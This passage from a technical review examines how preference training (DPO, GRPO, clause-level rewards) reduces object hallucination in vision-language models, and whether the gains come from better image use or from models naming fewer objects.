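| LLaVA-1.5, A-OKVQA | 86.3% → 89.5% | 68.1% → 78.0% | 18.2 → 11.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, GQA | 83.5% → 87.2% | 74.8% → 76.4% | 8.7 → 10.8 |

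The method improved accuracy on both kinds of lure, but clearly narrowed the gap between them only on A-OKVQA. The researchers used a different basic decoding method for each image collection, so the results on A-OKVQA and GQA are less comparable with the rest. *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a possible exception called CORAL, a decoding method that controls the expected share of false objects and helps particularly with popular and co-occurring lures.

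The closest test of whether plausible errors are harder to detect used only text. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on facts about invented people, varying how often a surname predicted details such as birth city, much as the presence of a table predicts a chair. As the association grew stronger, standard detection methods based on the model's confidence or internal activations became worse at catching false answers. Training models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective.

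They found a similar pattern in larger models, including GPT-5, on factual questions. When the subjects of a question and its answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, the models were more confident and more likely to repeat the same answer across ten attempts, even when that answer was wrong. Asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer is therefore least likely to correct errors that fit a strong association.

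## How does preference training lower hallucination rates?

Self-checks and decoding fixes do not change a model's weights, so the expectation that led it to report a nonexistent chair remains for the next picture. Preference training changes the weights to favour better-rated answers. This usually lowers hallucination rates, but it can do so in ways that do not depend on the image.

### From pairs of answers to a loss

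Developers used to train a separate reward model on people's ratings and then use reinforcement learning to raise the main model's reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced both steps with a single loss. Their derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model of pairwise choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ[r(A) − r(B)]

Here r is the reward, a hidden score for how good an answer is given the image and prompt. The function σ(u) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−u) turns the difference in rewards into a probability. Equal rewards give 50 percent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 percent.

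Training should raise the reward without moving the model too far from where it started, so the quantity to maximise includes a penalty:

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

The reference model is a frozen copy of the base model, and β sets the cost of moving away from it. The model that maximises this quantity gives each answer y the probability

p(y) = p_ref(y) × exp[r(y) ÷ β] ÷ Z

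where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z is impractical because it is a sum over every possible answer. But we can solve for the reward:

r(y) = β log [p(y) ÷ p_ref(y)] + β log Z

Two answers to the same prompt have the same Z, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model then gives to the rater's actual choice:

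loss = −log σ(β log [p(chosen) ÷ p_ref(chosen)] − β log [p(rejected) ÷ p_ref(rejected)])

The first logarithm inside σ measures how much more probable training has made the chosen answer, and the second does the same for the rejected one. Both are zero at the start, when the loss is log 2, or 0.69. The smaller β is, the more the probabilities have to change to reach the same loss. Training steps are largest for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

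### What one pair of captions can change

Suppose a picture shows a kitchen with a table and no chair. The chosen caption is "A kitchen with a table." and the rejected one is "A kitchen with a table and a chair." A caption's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The first five words are the same in both captions, so their probabilities cancel in the loss, and only what follows "table" can affect it.

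The table shows three changes that lower the loss about equally, with invented probabilities and β at 0.1. All other probabilities stay the same.

| Change | Full stop after "table" | "and" after "table" | "chair" after "and a" | "chair" after "and a" if the picture has one | Loss on this pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| End the caption sooner | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
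| Name chairs less in every picture | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Name chairs less only where there are none | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Only the last change requires the model to use the image. To favour that change over naming fewer chairs in every caption, the training data would also need preference pairs for pictures with chairs, in which the chosen caption names the chair. Even then, the model could learn to end other captions sooner.

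In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO needs images by deleting all of them from the training data. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 preference pairs. With or without images in training, it scored about the same on MMHalBench, a set of open-ended questions about images whose answers GPT-4 grades from 0 to 6. Ordinary DPO had raised that score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so the experiment shows that a small improvement did not need images, though a larger one might.

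They also found that the chosen answer often becomes less probable during DPO. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability drops more.

mDPO adds a second kind of preference pair, which keeps the answer the same and contrasts the original image with a randomly cropped one. It also penalises the model when the chosen answer loses probability. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of AMBER responses with a hallucination was 34.7 percent before training, 34.5 percent after DPO and 24.5 percent after mDPO, while coverage of real objects stayed above 51 percent. Bunny's rate fell further, from 64.9 to 37.7 percent, but its coverage also fell, from 75.6 to 67.4 percent.

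Preference training can even make a model rely more on text. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B conflicting evidence in an image and in text. The model mostly followed whichever came second. DPO made it lean slightly less towards the image when the image came second, but more towards the text when the text came second.

### Where the pairs come from

Some preference pairs come from people who edit a model's answer to match the picture, and the edited version becomes the chosen answer. *MCM-DPO* (2025) trained LLaVA-1.6 on RLHF-V, a dataset of such corrections. Ordinary DPO lowered the share of AMBER responses with a hallucination from 48.6 to 38.9 percent, while coverage stayed at 61.0 percent. But in results that Wang and colleagues collected from other papers, LLaVA-1.5-13B's coverage fell from 51.0 to 46.1 percent after training on RLHF-V.

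AI feedback is cheaper, but judge models also respond to style. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) added phrases such as "appears to be" to 96 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B without changing the claims. Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all scored the edited answers higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on average, though each flagged only one to three fewer answers as hallucinated. DPO still transfers this preference to the trained model. In a dataset labelled by judge models, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones, and after training on it LLaVA-1.5-7B hedged 2.3 times as often, which does not by itself remove false objects from its captions.

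A program can also rank answers by their CHAIR scores. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-1.5-7B write two answers to each prompt and used an object detector to list what was in the picture. They used the answer with the lower CHAIRi as the chosen one and discarded ties, which left about 70,000 pairs.

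This rule favours answers that leave objects out or repeat real ones, as with the kitchen captions scored earlier. On AMBER, training with β at 0.5 lowered CHAIRi from 7.6 to 3.8 percent and coverage from 51.7 to 48.7 percent. With β at 0.2, which allows larger changes, CHAIRi fell to 3.0 percent and coverage to 46.6 percent.

In self-rewarding, the model's own outputs or activations supply the labels. Liang and colleagues broke LLaVA's activations down into features, some of which respond to the same concept in images and text. They scored each answer by how many of its features the image also activated:

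grounding score = shared features active in both answer and image ÷ shared features active in the answer

DPO on these labels reduced hallucinations more than DPO on a judge model's labels, across three models and three benchmarks. But the score can only be as good as the image features. If the image tokens suggest a bench that isn't in the image, as in the skateboarder example, the bench would still score as grounded.

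*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how much the labels matter by training a 2-billion-parameter model on its own answers. CHAIRi fell from 8.3 percent to 7.3 percent with verified labels, to 7.9 percent when a reward model picked the better answer, and to 8.2 percent with random labels. Random labels thus produced only a tenth of the improvement that verified labels did, although the paper concludes that labels add little. The verified set was also larger, at about 3,500 pairs compared with 2,000.

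The last source of rejected answers is inserted errors. *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) used 180,000 pairs whose rejected answers came from weakening the image or from having a language model add mistakes. During DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B quickly learned to separate the easy pairs but made less progress on the hard ones, where the two answers differed little. *DA-DPO* therefore raised β for easy pairs, which keeps the model closer to its starting point on them. A caption with one plausible chair added would probably make a hard pair, because the base model already gives that caption a high probability.

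### Would a judge notice that the chair is missing?

Human correction and AI feedback work only if the rater notices the error. People who know what kitchens contain, and judge models that learned from similar pictures, may overlook the same plausible false objects that the model in training invents. This is still a hypothesis, because none of these studies compared how often raters miss plausible and implausible false objects in the same pictures.

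Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward difference that best fits raters' choices between two captions is the log odds of those choices. Suppose raters penalize implausible errors more than plausible ones, preferring the caption without a false elephant 95 percent of the time but the one without a false chair only 60 percent of the time. The reward difference is then 2.9 for the elephant and 0.4 for the chair, so training discourages the false chair much less. If raters liked the extra detail enough to choose the caption with the chair more than half the time, training would encourage the error.

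Some related findings make this plausible. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that informative answers distract judge models from the image, even when the models can answer the question correctly themselves. In one example, once a judge had its own answer for comparison, it rejected an answer that named a park the image did not identify. Extra detail is not the same as plausible detail, though. *HalLoc* (2025) reports that models perform poorly on questions about attributes and scenes that often occur together, but those models were answering questions, not rating answers.

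Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) guarded against this kind of error in *Beyond Saying Less* by telling the model that labelled their training images to mark an object as absent if only the context implied it. A bookshelf alone did not count as evidence of a book. They did not measure how often the model would have made the mistake without that instruction.

### Does a helpful caption strengthen the preference?

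Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, tested whether preference training teaches a model to use extra context. Their training examples come from SENTINEL, the method by Peng and colleagues, and include an accurate partial caption alongside the image and question. They use the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss as a preference score, S. The contextual preference gain is the difference the caption makes to this score:

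gain = S(image, question and caption) − S(image and question)

Ko and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B with DPO and two variants of it, then measured the gain on 2,000 training examples. It was close to zero for most of them. Among several models, those with a larger gain hallucinated less. They conclude that ordinary preference training is "context-blind".

That conclusion is too strong, because S compares the trained model with the reference model. A gain of zero means training did not change how much the caption affects the choice between the two answers. The reference model may already have used the caption well. The image also stays in the input both times, so the gain does not directly measure whether the model uses the image. A model that got all it needed from the image would have little use for the caption and could also have a gain near zero.

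The paper's method, C²-DPO, adds one term to the loss that rewards a larger gain and another that keeps the chosen answer ahead when the caption is missing. The table gives the percentage of responses that contain a hallucination.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Object HalBench | Qwen2-VL-2B, Object HalBench | Qwen2-VL-2B, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 16.1% | 35.5% |
| DPO without captions | 27.4% | 6.0% | 39.9% |
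| DPO with captions | 5.9% | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| C²-DPO | 4.8% | 1.6% | 16.1% |

Adding captions to ordinary DPO lowered hallucination rates much more than the subsequent addition of C²-DPO's extra terms. The gain stayed near or below zero throughout DPO training with captions, so hallucination rates can fall sharply even when the gain is low. The comparison leaves out coverage, so we can't tell how many real objects the models still named.

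Ko and colleagues also trained versions that contrasted the full input with one whose image was missing or noisy. These did as well as C²-DPO on Object HalBench, but on AMBER they reached only about 18 percent, slightly worse than DPO with captions. The researchers used the altered images only for training. Measuring the gain from DPO with and without the image would test more directly whether DPO makes a model rely on the image more.

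### When the chosen answers are shorter

Khayatan and colleagues developed HalluVL-DPO, alongside their HalluScope benchmark, to teach models to reject questions about absent objects. They generated about 27,000 images and had each model write most of its own training answers. A language model then gave each pair of answers a weight of 1 if they were nearly identical, 2 if they differed in details, and 3 if they differed in an object. Training multiplies each pair's DPO loss by its weight.

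They made pairs in four ways. In the simplest, the prompt for only one of the two answers includes a hint about which objects are present. When Qwen2-VL-7B wrote captions this way, the chosen answers averaged 95 tokens and the rejected ones 185. Training on these caption pairs alone shortened the model's captions by more than 70 percent. This is the "end the caption sooner" change from the kitchen example on a large scale.

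Two other methods keep the lengths similar. One gives a correct hint for the chosen caption and a false hint for the rejected one, and these captions averaged 106 and 103 tokens. The other replaces one sentence, usually late in a finished caption, with a false claim such as "There is an oven visible in the image", and lets the model continue. Those captions averaged 173 and 172 tokens. The fourth method has a language model change a detail in a correct answer, such as the colour of some lights. The final training set used the first three methods equally for its caption pairs, so a third of the pairs still favoured short captions.

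When a question wrongly assumed that an object was present, LLaVA-1.5-7B denied its presence 6 percent of the time before preference training and 85 percent after. Qwen2-VL-7B's rate rose from 58 to 83 percent. LLaVA also said yes less often to direct questions about plausible but absent objects, but it missed more objects that were present. The published scores are enough to calculate LLaVA's sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c).

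| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Hits | False alarms, consistent lures | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 42% | 1.8 | −0.7 |
| 9,000 pairs that differ in details | 88% | 25% | 1.9 | −0.3 |
| 9,000 pairs that differ in an object | 75% | 11% | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Full method, with weights | 84% | 19% | 1.9 | −0.1 |

Preference training made LLaVA less ready to say yes on these questions, but its sensitivity, or ability to tell a present object from a plausible absent one, hardly changed under any of the training sets. The shift away from yes was largest with pairs that differ in an object. Khayatan and colleagues explain that the chosen answer in such pairs is more often a denial. They consider the extra misses acceptable where false claims do more harm than omissions.

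### Rewarding each clause separately

DPO usually learns from a fixed set of answers. In GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model writes several new answers to each prompt during training, and those that score above the group's average become more probable. The score applies equally to every token in an answer. If a caption correctly names a refrigerator and a sink but adds an oven, a low score also makes the model less likely to name the refrigerator and the sink.

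Long and colleagues compared these methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their caption score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and coverage:

caption score = 2 × (1 − CHAIRi) × coverage ÷ [(1 − CHAIRi) + coverage]

For this score they count each kind of object once per caption, so repetition doesn't help.

| Training | Caption score, AMBER | Yes/no accuracy, AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 83.9% |
| DPO | 77.7 | 71.8% |
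| GRPO | 69.9 | 83.8% |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 87.4% |

GRPO lowered the score because the model's responses contained less information. Before training, CHAIRi was 4.9 percent and coverage was 64.0 percent. If GRPO did not raise CHAIRi, a score of 69.9 implies that coverage fell to about 54 or 55 percent. On a separate test with detailed descriptions, the average number of facts per response fell from 41.6 to 31.7.

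SCAPO splits each caption into clauses and rewards each clause separately. The examples here are invented and describe a kitchen with a refrigerator and a sink but no oven.

| Clause, in order | Why | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a refrigerator on the left" | Names a new real object and no false ones | +1 |
| "The refrigerator is white" | Only repeats a real object | 0 |
| "A sink stands beside an oven" | Contains a false object | −1 |
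| "The atmosphere is welcoming" | Names no object that the program can check | −0.1 |

The false oven now removes the reward for the sink but not for the refrigerator. A clause with several new objects earns no more than a clause with one, so the model gains nothing by cramming objects together. The reward still encourages some guesses, because a clause with one uncertain object earns a positive reward on average if the object is more likely than not to be there. At the odds of 4 to 3 in the earlier chair example, naming the chair would still earn 0.14 on average. The model has to learn to judge the chair less likely before it gains by leaving the chair out.

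Clause rewards also need labels for most of the objects a model might mention. Long and colleagues built the DOPA dataset from 5,000 COCO training images and 160 kinds of object that Qwen2.5-VL often names. Qwen3.6-27B marked every kind as present or absent in every image. People then checked 30 random images for each kind, and the researchers revised the instructions and repeated the check until they found no errors. Even with 30 correct labels, the error rate for a kind could be nearly 10 percent. Random images also include few scenes where an absent object would fit especially well.

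With DOPA's labels, the program could check an average of 5.1 objects per caption, compared with 2.7 with COCO's labels. SCAPO raised coverage on AMBER to 73.2 percent with DOPA but only to 66.1 percent with COCO. GRPO also used DOPA but still shortened captions, so the denser labels were not enough to prevent this.

The higher AMBER caption score came almost entirely from better coverage, since CHAIRi fell only from 4.9 to 4.8 percent. On new images with DOPA-style labels, the false share fell more clearly, from 11.8 to 9.4 percent, and coverage rose from 50.5 to 69.6 percent. This second test used the same vocabulary and labelling procedure as the training, so it may favour the method.

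Most of SCAPO's improvement on yes/no questions came from having the model describe the picture first and then answer with that description in the prompt. The untrained model reached 86.9 percent when it did the same, so training added only half a point.

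## Does preference training remove the errors or hide them?

Preference training can lower a hallucination rate even if the model gets no better at telling whether an object is there. Suppose a model describes 200 kitchens, half of them with an oven. It mentions an oven in 80 of the kitchens that have one and in 20 of those that don't, so 20 percent of the ovens it mentions are false. After training, it mentions 60 real ovens and 8 false ones. The false share has fallen to 12 percent, but sensitivity (d′) is still about 1.7 because the model has only become more reluctant to mention ovens. If it still mentioned 80 real ovens and only 8 false ones, d′ would rise to about 2.2.

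The first of these changes hides errors and the second removes them. A third possibility is that training changes how the model turns its internal information into an answer, which researchers call the readout, without changing the information itself. For example, before training, a model may carry information that there is no oven, in a form that a probe can detect, but not use it in its answers.

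| Outcome | Present and absent objects in the answers | Present and absent objects inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Better separated | Better separated or unchanged |
| Hiding | Separated as before, with fewer claims | Unchanged |
| Changed readout | Better or worse separated | Unchanged |

Preference training can remove errors by changing the readout if the model starts to use information it had ignored. Its answers would then look the same as those of a model that had learned to see better, but a readout that works for captions might not work for other kinds of questions.

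### How much can the base model achieve by stopping early?

Lee compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with four public preference-trained versions of it. RLAIF-V learned from AI feedback, CHAIR-DPO from CHAIR scores, CSR from self-rewarding with help from CLIP, and HA-DPO from rejected answers with inserted errors. All four mentioned fewer false objects than the base model but also left out more real ones.

To find out how much of the improvement came from saying less, Lee made the base model say less too. At every step of a caption, Lee added a constant to the logit of the end-of-sequence token. Under greedy decoding this changes none of the other words, so the base model writes the same caption as before and ends it sooner. Lee chose the constant that brought the base model's object recall to that of the trained model, using half of the images to choose it and the other half to compare the models. The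 comparison gives three quantities:

raw gain = CHAIRi of the base model − CHAIRi of the trained model

remaining gain = CHAIRi of the base model stopped early − CHAIRi of the trained model

stopping share = 1 − remaining gain ÷ raw gain

CHAIR-DPO, for example, lowered CHAIRi from 14.39 to 3.90 percent, a raw gain of 10.49 points. Its object recall also fell, from 80.5 to 65.1 percent. When the base model stopped early enough to have the same recall, its CHAIRi was about 6.29 percent, which leaves a remaining gain of 2.39 points:

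stopping share = 1 − 2.39 ÷ 10.49 = 0.77

Early stopping thus reproduced 77 percent of the improvement without training. The table gives the results for all four models on 500 COCO images. It also gives the share of the improvement that early stopping reproduced on 500 other images.

| Model | CHAIRi | Object recall | Kinds of object per caption | Words per caption | Stopping share | Stopping share, other images |
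|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 14.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 90 | | |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93 | 61% | 58% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 78 | 77% | 61% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75 | 86% | 74% |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 84 | unclear | unclear |

HA-DPO's raw gain is too small to estimate its stopping share with any precision. For the other three models, the share is between 58 and 86 percent. The four models also gained little overall on F1, which penalizes both false and missing objects. Lee calculated this score from the kinds of object in each caption, and none of the models improved on the base model by a statistically reliable amount.

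Matching captions by length instead of recall would have missed most of this. When Lee stopped the base model at the trained models' word counts, it reproduced only 0 to 22 percent of the gain for RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR. Captions from CHAIR-DPO and CSR are nearly as long as the base model's, and RLAIF-V's are slightly longer, but all three models name about a third fewer kinds of object.

The stopping share varies with the benchmark. On AMBER it was 20 percent for RLAIF-V, whose coverage hardly fell there, 64 percent for CHAIR-DPO and 103 percent for CSR. A better way of shortening the base model's descriptions than early stopping might reproduce more of the gain. Asking the base model to describe the image "briefly" gave a CHAIRi of 11.5 percent, compared with 13.2 percent for early stopping at the same recall, although the difference was statistically reliable only on AMBER.

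Lee's choice of models matters too. A fifth version, POVID, passed the technical checks, but Lee left it out of the main comparison because it didn't lower recall. Including it would not have made preference training look better, since its CHAIRi was only 0.7 points below the base model's and more of its captions contained a false object than the base model's did. Long and colleagues used a different training method, with clause-by-clause rewards, and avoided the loss of recall.

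### Does a model need the image to know when to stop?

A model's decision to stop a caption early can depend on the image, so early stopping may do more than hide errors. Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024), in *Less is More*, measured how probable LLaVA-1.5-7B made the end-of-sequence token after each sentence of a caption. The probability rose when they added noise to the image, which left less to describe. It fell when they attached a second image or hid the caption's first 30 tokens from the model. So the model was more likely to stop once the text covered what it could make out.

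Ordinary instruction tuning can weaken this tendency. The training captions contain details the model may not be able to see, and training makes stopping less likely wherever such a caption continues. Yue and colleagues changed the loss so that it no longer lowered the end token's probability at those points. After one more pass through its instruction data, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote 76 words per caption instead of 101, and the share of captions with a false object fell from 50.0 to 36.8 percent, while object recall fell only from 77.1 to 74.3 percent. Cutting off the ends of captions, or favouring short captions during decoding, either prevented fewer errors or reduced recall more.

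Although this was not preference training, it means that some of the improvement Lee reproduced by early stopping may depend on visual information, because Lee adds a constant to a logit that already reflects what the model has and hasn't described. The stopping share measures how much of the gain was available without preference training, and hiding in the strict sense could account for only part of that share.

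### Why don't the missing objects come back?

If the trained models left out objects only because they stopped too soon, making them write more should bring the objects back. Lee tested this by lowering the logit of the end token by up to 10. RLAIF-V recovered 2 percent of its lost recall, CSR 4 percent and CHAIR-DPO 9 percent.

The extra text was mostly repetition. CHAIR-DPO's captions grew from 78 to 117 words on average, which added 989 object mentions across the 500 images, but only 38 of them named a kind of object not already in the caption. RLAIF-V added a closing remark about a bride and groom enjoying their cake to one caption that had already mentioned the people and the cake.

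Early stopping can therefore match much of what these models achieve, but the models don't work by stopping early. Between the 20th and the 100th token, CHAIR-DPO and CSR mentioned objects nearly as often as the base model did, but they named only 39 to 68 percent as many new kinds of object. The training had taught them to keep writing about objects they had already mentioned.

Many of the real objects that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR missed were not hard to see, since the base model named almost half of them in its captions of the same images. The trained models dropped 3 to 7 percent of the real objects in the first third of the base model's list, but 36 to 51 percent of those in the last third, where false objects are also more common.

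Lee then added objects missing from the trained models' captions, using those the base model had named with high confidence. This brought recall to within a point of the base model's, but more than half of the added objects were false. With each kind of object counted once per caption, RLAIF-V's false share rose from 8.4 to 21.6 percent, compared with 26.9 percent for the base model. Compared with base captions stopped at the same recall, RLAIF-V kept an advantage of about 3 points, while CHAIR-DPO and CSR no longer had a clear advantage. Because the additions carried over the base model's mistakes, this test doesn't show what the trained models would have done if they had found the objects themselves.

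### What is left at equal recall?

At the same recall, CHAIRi was lower than the base model's by 4.3 to 5.0 points for RLAIF-V, 2.4 to 4.6 for CHAIR-DPO, and 1.3 to 2.5 for CSR. These figures make models that repeat themselves look better than they are, and the trained models' captions were 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as base-model captions with the same recall.

Repetition does not affect the share of captions with any false object. At equal recall on the first set of images, that share was 14.8 percent for RLAIF-V, compared with 22.4 percent for the base model, and 14.0 percent for CHAIR-DPO, compared with 18.6 percent. CSR did no better than the base model (21.0 percent compared with 20.0), so repetition could account for its remaining gain in CHAIRi.

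Lee also checked whether the remaining gains depended on the image. The base model's 500 captions contained 3,177 mentions of real objects and 534 of false ones. Lee measured how much each trained model had changed the log probability of these words, given the same preceding text. A model that has learned to use the image better should have lowered the probability of false objects more than that of real ones, and this difference should shrink when the prompt contains another image.

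| Model | Change for real objects | Change for false objects | Preference for real objects | Preference with a different image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | −2.70 | −6.92 | 4.21 | 0.85 |
| CHAIR-DPO | −0.03 | −0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| CSR | 0.05 | −0.27 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| HA-DPO | −0.03 | −0.11 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

At these points, RLAIF-V became about 1,000 times less likely to name the false objects and about 15 times less likely to name the real ones. Most of the difference between these two drops disappeared when the model was given the wrong image, so it came from what the image showed. This is the best evidence in the study that preference training removed errors. The drop for real objects fits the model's lower recall.

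CHAIR-DPO made the false objects about 40 percent less probable, and the reduction was the same when the model was given an unrelated image. The model must therefore have relied on the text, perhaps on which words are often wrong or how late they appear in the caption. Ko and colleagues point out that DPO compares two answers to one fixed input, so its loss doesn't directly reward a stronger preference when the input contains more evidence. RLAIF-V shows that preference training can still teach a model to use the image, although we can't tell from the comparison which part of its training was responsible.

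Lee describes a concurrent study by Bu and Gao that also matched recall, in their case by truncating the base captions. They asked how many of the avoided false objects a simple probe could have identified, beyond what random deletion at the same positions would achieve. RLAIF-V's improvement was again the hardest to reproduce.

### What happens when someone asks about the object?

Captions show only the objects a model mentions. In POPE, the model answers a direct question about each object, and Lee reports the results separately for random lures and for lures that often occur with the objects in the picture. The published accuracies and yes-rates are enough to calculate hits and false alarms. The last two columns are for co-occurring lures.

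| Model | Hits | False alarms, random lures | False alarms, co-occurring lures | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 79% | 2.2% | 8.8% | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| RLAIF-V | 66% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 77% | 1.7% | 7.5% | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| CSR | 79% | 2.0% | 8.6% | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| HA-DPO | 75% | 1.6% | 7.5% | 2.1 | 0.4 |

None of the models became clearly better at separating present objects from absent ones. Lee confirmed this without relying on the assumptions behind d′, by adding a constant to the base model's log odds of "yes" so that it said yes as often as each trained model. The shifted base model's accuracy was within 0.8 points of the trained model's for every kind of lure, and the two gave the same answer to 94 to 99 percent of the questions. RLAIF-V's d′ is 0.1 higher than the base model's, but the shifted base model was just as accurate, so the difference probably comes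 from the formula for d′.

Preference training seems to have changed what CSR and CHAIR-DPO mention in captions much more than what they confirm when asked. CSR's caption recall fell by more than 14 points and its CHAIRi by more than half. But when asked about objects directly, it recognised as many present ones as the base model did and said yes to almost as many plausible absent ones. CHAIR-DPO's answers changed only slightly more. The two tests use different questions and images, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

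RLAIF-V answered yes less often, but its discrimination was no better here, even though it uses the image when writing captions. The improvement might be limited to writing descriptions or too small to detect with one-word answers.

### A speech recogniser that learned to keep quiet

Speech recognition offers a similar case, though with supervised fine-tuning on correct transcripts instead of preference training. OpenAI's speech-to-text model Whisper often outputs a stock phrase such as "thank you for watching" when a recording contains no speech. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested several versions on 1,168 recordings of sounds without a voice. The large-v3 version produced words for 89.9 percent of them. A Malay version, whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training data, did so for 9.3 percent.

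The Malay version also missed real speech. It recovered 41.1 percent of phrases that were actually spoken, compared with 69.8 percent for large-v3, and it wrote nothing for 58 percent of clips with repeated speech. Some of this loss may have other causes, because the developers specialised the model in Malay and built it on a different version of Whisper with a smaller decoder. It did badly in other languages too.

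Zolkepli then ran a more controlled test of a remedy that trains the model on two kinds of clips. Some contained no speech, and the correct transcript was empty. In others, a synthetic voice spoke the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, and the correct transcript contained them. Zolkepli fine-tuned 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training included the spoken phrases. Including them reduced invented words on voice-free audio in 31 pairs and improved recovery of spoken phrases in 32. In the best model, recovery rose to 82.7 percent and the share of silent clips with invented words fell from 61.9 to 2.4 percent.

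A model trained only on examples that leave a phrase out learns to write less. To learn when the phrase is justified, it also needs examples in which the phrase is correct. For captions, this would mean preference pairs that reject mentioning an oven when the kitchen has none and favour mentioning it when the kitchen has one. Nobody has tested this on captions with matched pairs, so the parallel is only suggestive.

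### Do the causes of an error survive training?

A model may also stop making an error but keep the internal mechanism that caused it. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such a mechanism in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using only text. They asked each model every trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then used a classifier to find the neurons whose activity best predicted the wrong answers.

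Fewer than one neuron in 1,000 was enough to predict errors on new trivia questions with 70 to 84 percent accuracy, compared with 56 to 68 percent for the same number of random neurons. When the researchers amplified the selected neurons, the models generally became more likely to follow misleading text and to accept false premises, such as the one in a question about the colour of a cat's feathers. The cat question resembles the one about the logo on a cap that isn't in the picture.

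The same neurons predicted errors in the base models, before instruction tuning. In most of the models, instruction tuning changed these neurons' weights less than those of other neurons. Gao and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates these circuits and that later training largely preserves them.

This finding fits the idea that training after pretraining leaves the source of an error unchanged, but it doesn't show that the errors are hidden. A neuron that is active during wrong answers might signal uncertainty, and a model might keep the neuron but learn to decline to answer when it is active. The study also can't isolate the effect of preference training, because it compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and it did not involve images.

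### The same information, read out differently

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) is the most direct test of a changed readout, again using only text. It covers six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions, where post-training means all training after pretraining, including instruction tuning and preference training. For each model, Laubrock compared the sensitivity of its answers with that of probes trained on its internal activations.

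In one task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' answers were often near or below chance. A below-chance result means that the model rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by an average of 0.34 across the six model families.

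In another task, the models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Here post-training improved the answers. Probes scored at or near the maximum d′ of 4.54 in every model before and after post-training, but several base models answered badly. The table gives the d′ of the answers for two models whose developers released versions from each stage.

| Judgment | Model | Base model | After instruction tuning | Final model |
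|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of textbook summaries | OLMo 2 7B | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| Author of textbook summaries | Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Negated statements | OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Negated statements | Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Most of the change came with instruction tuning, and the later preference stages added little. However, on the chat messages, a version of OLMo 3 got worse only after preference training. So the study shows that post-training can change a readout in either direction, but it provides less evidence about preference training than its title might suggest.

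An unchanged probe score doesn't prove that the representation is unchanged. Laubrock took the internal states that the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 had computed for a negated statement and inserted them into the base model at layer 12. This transferred 82 percent of the improvement from instruction tuning. Tuning must therefore have changed how the model represented the statement, even though a probe could decode perfectly whether it was true in both models. In Apertus, the same insertion transferred at most 23 percent, and most of the improvement was in the states after the statement, where the model forms its answer.

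A small amount of training redirected the readout. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 correctly labelled judgments about who had written a news text. On newspaper articles from another source, the d′ of its answers reached 2.18, compared with −0.06 after training with random labels. On the chat messages it fell to −0.58, well below chance, although probes could still tell the authors apart there almost as well as before. The correct labels had taught the model to rely on signs of AI authorship that worked in news but were misleading in chats. The same problem could arise if preference pairs all come from one collection of photographs.

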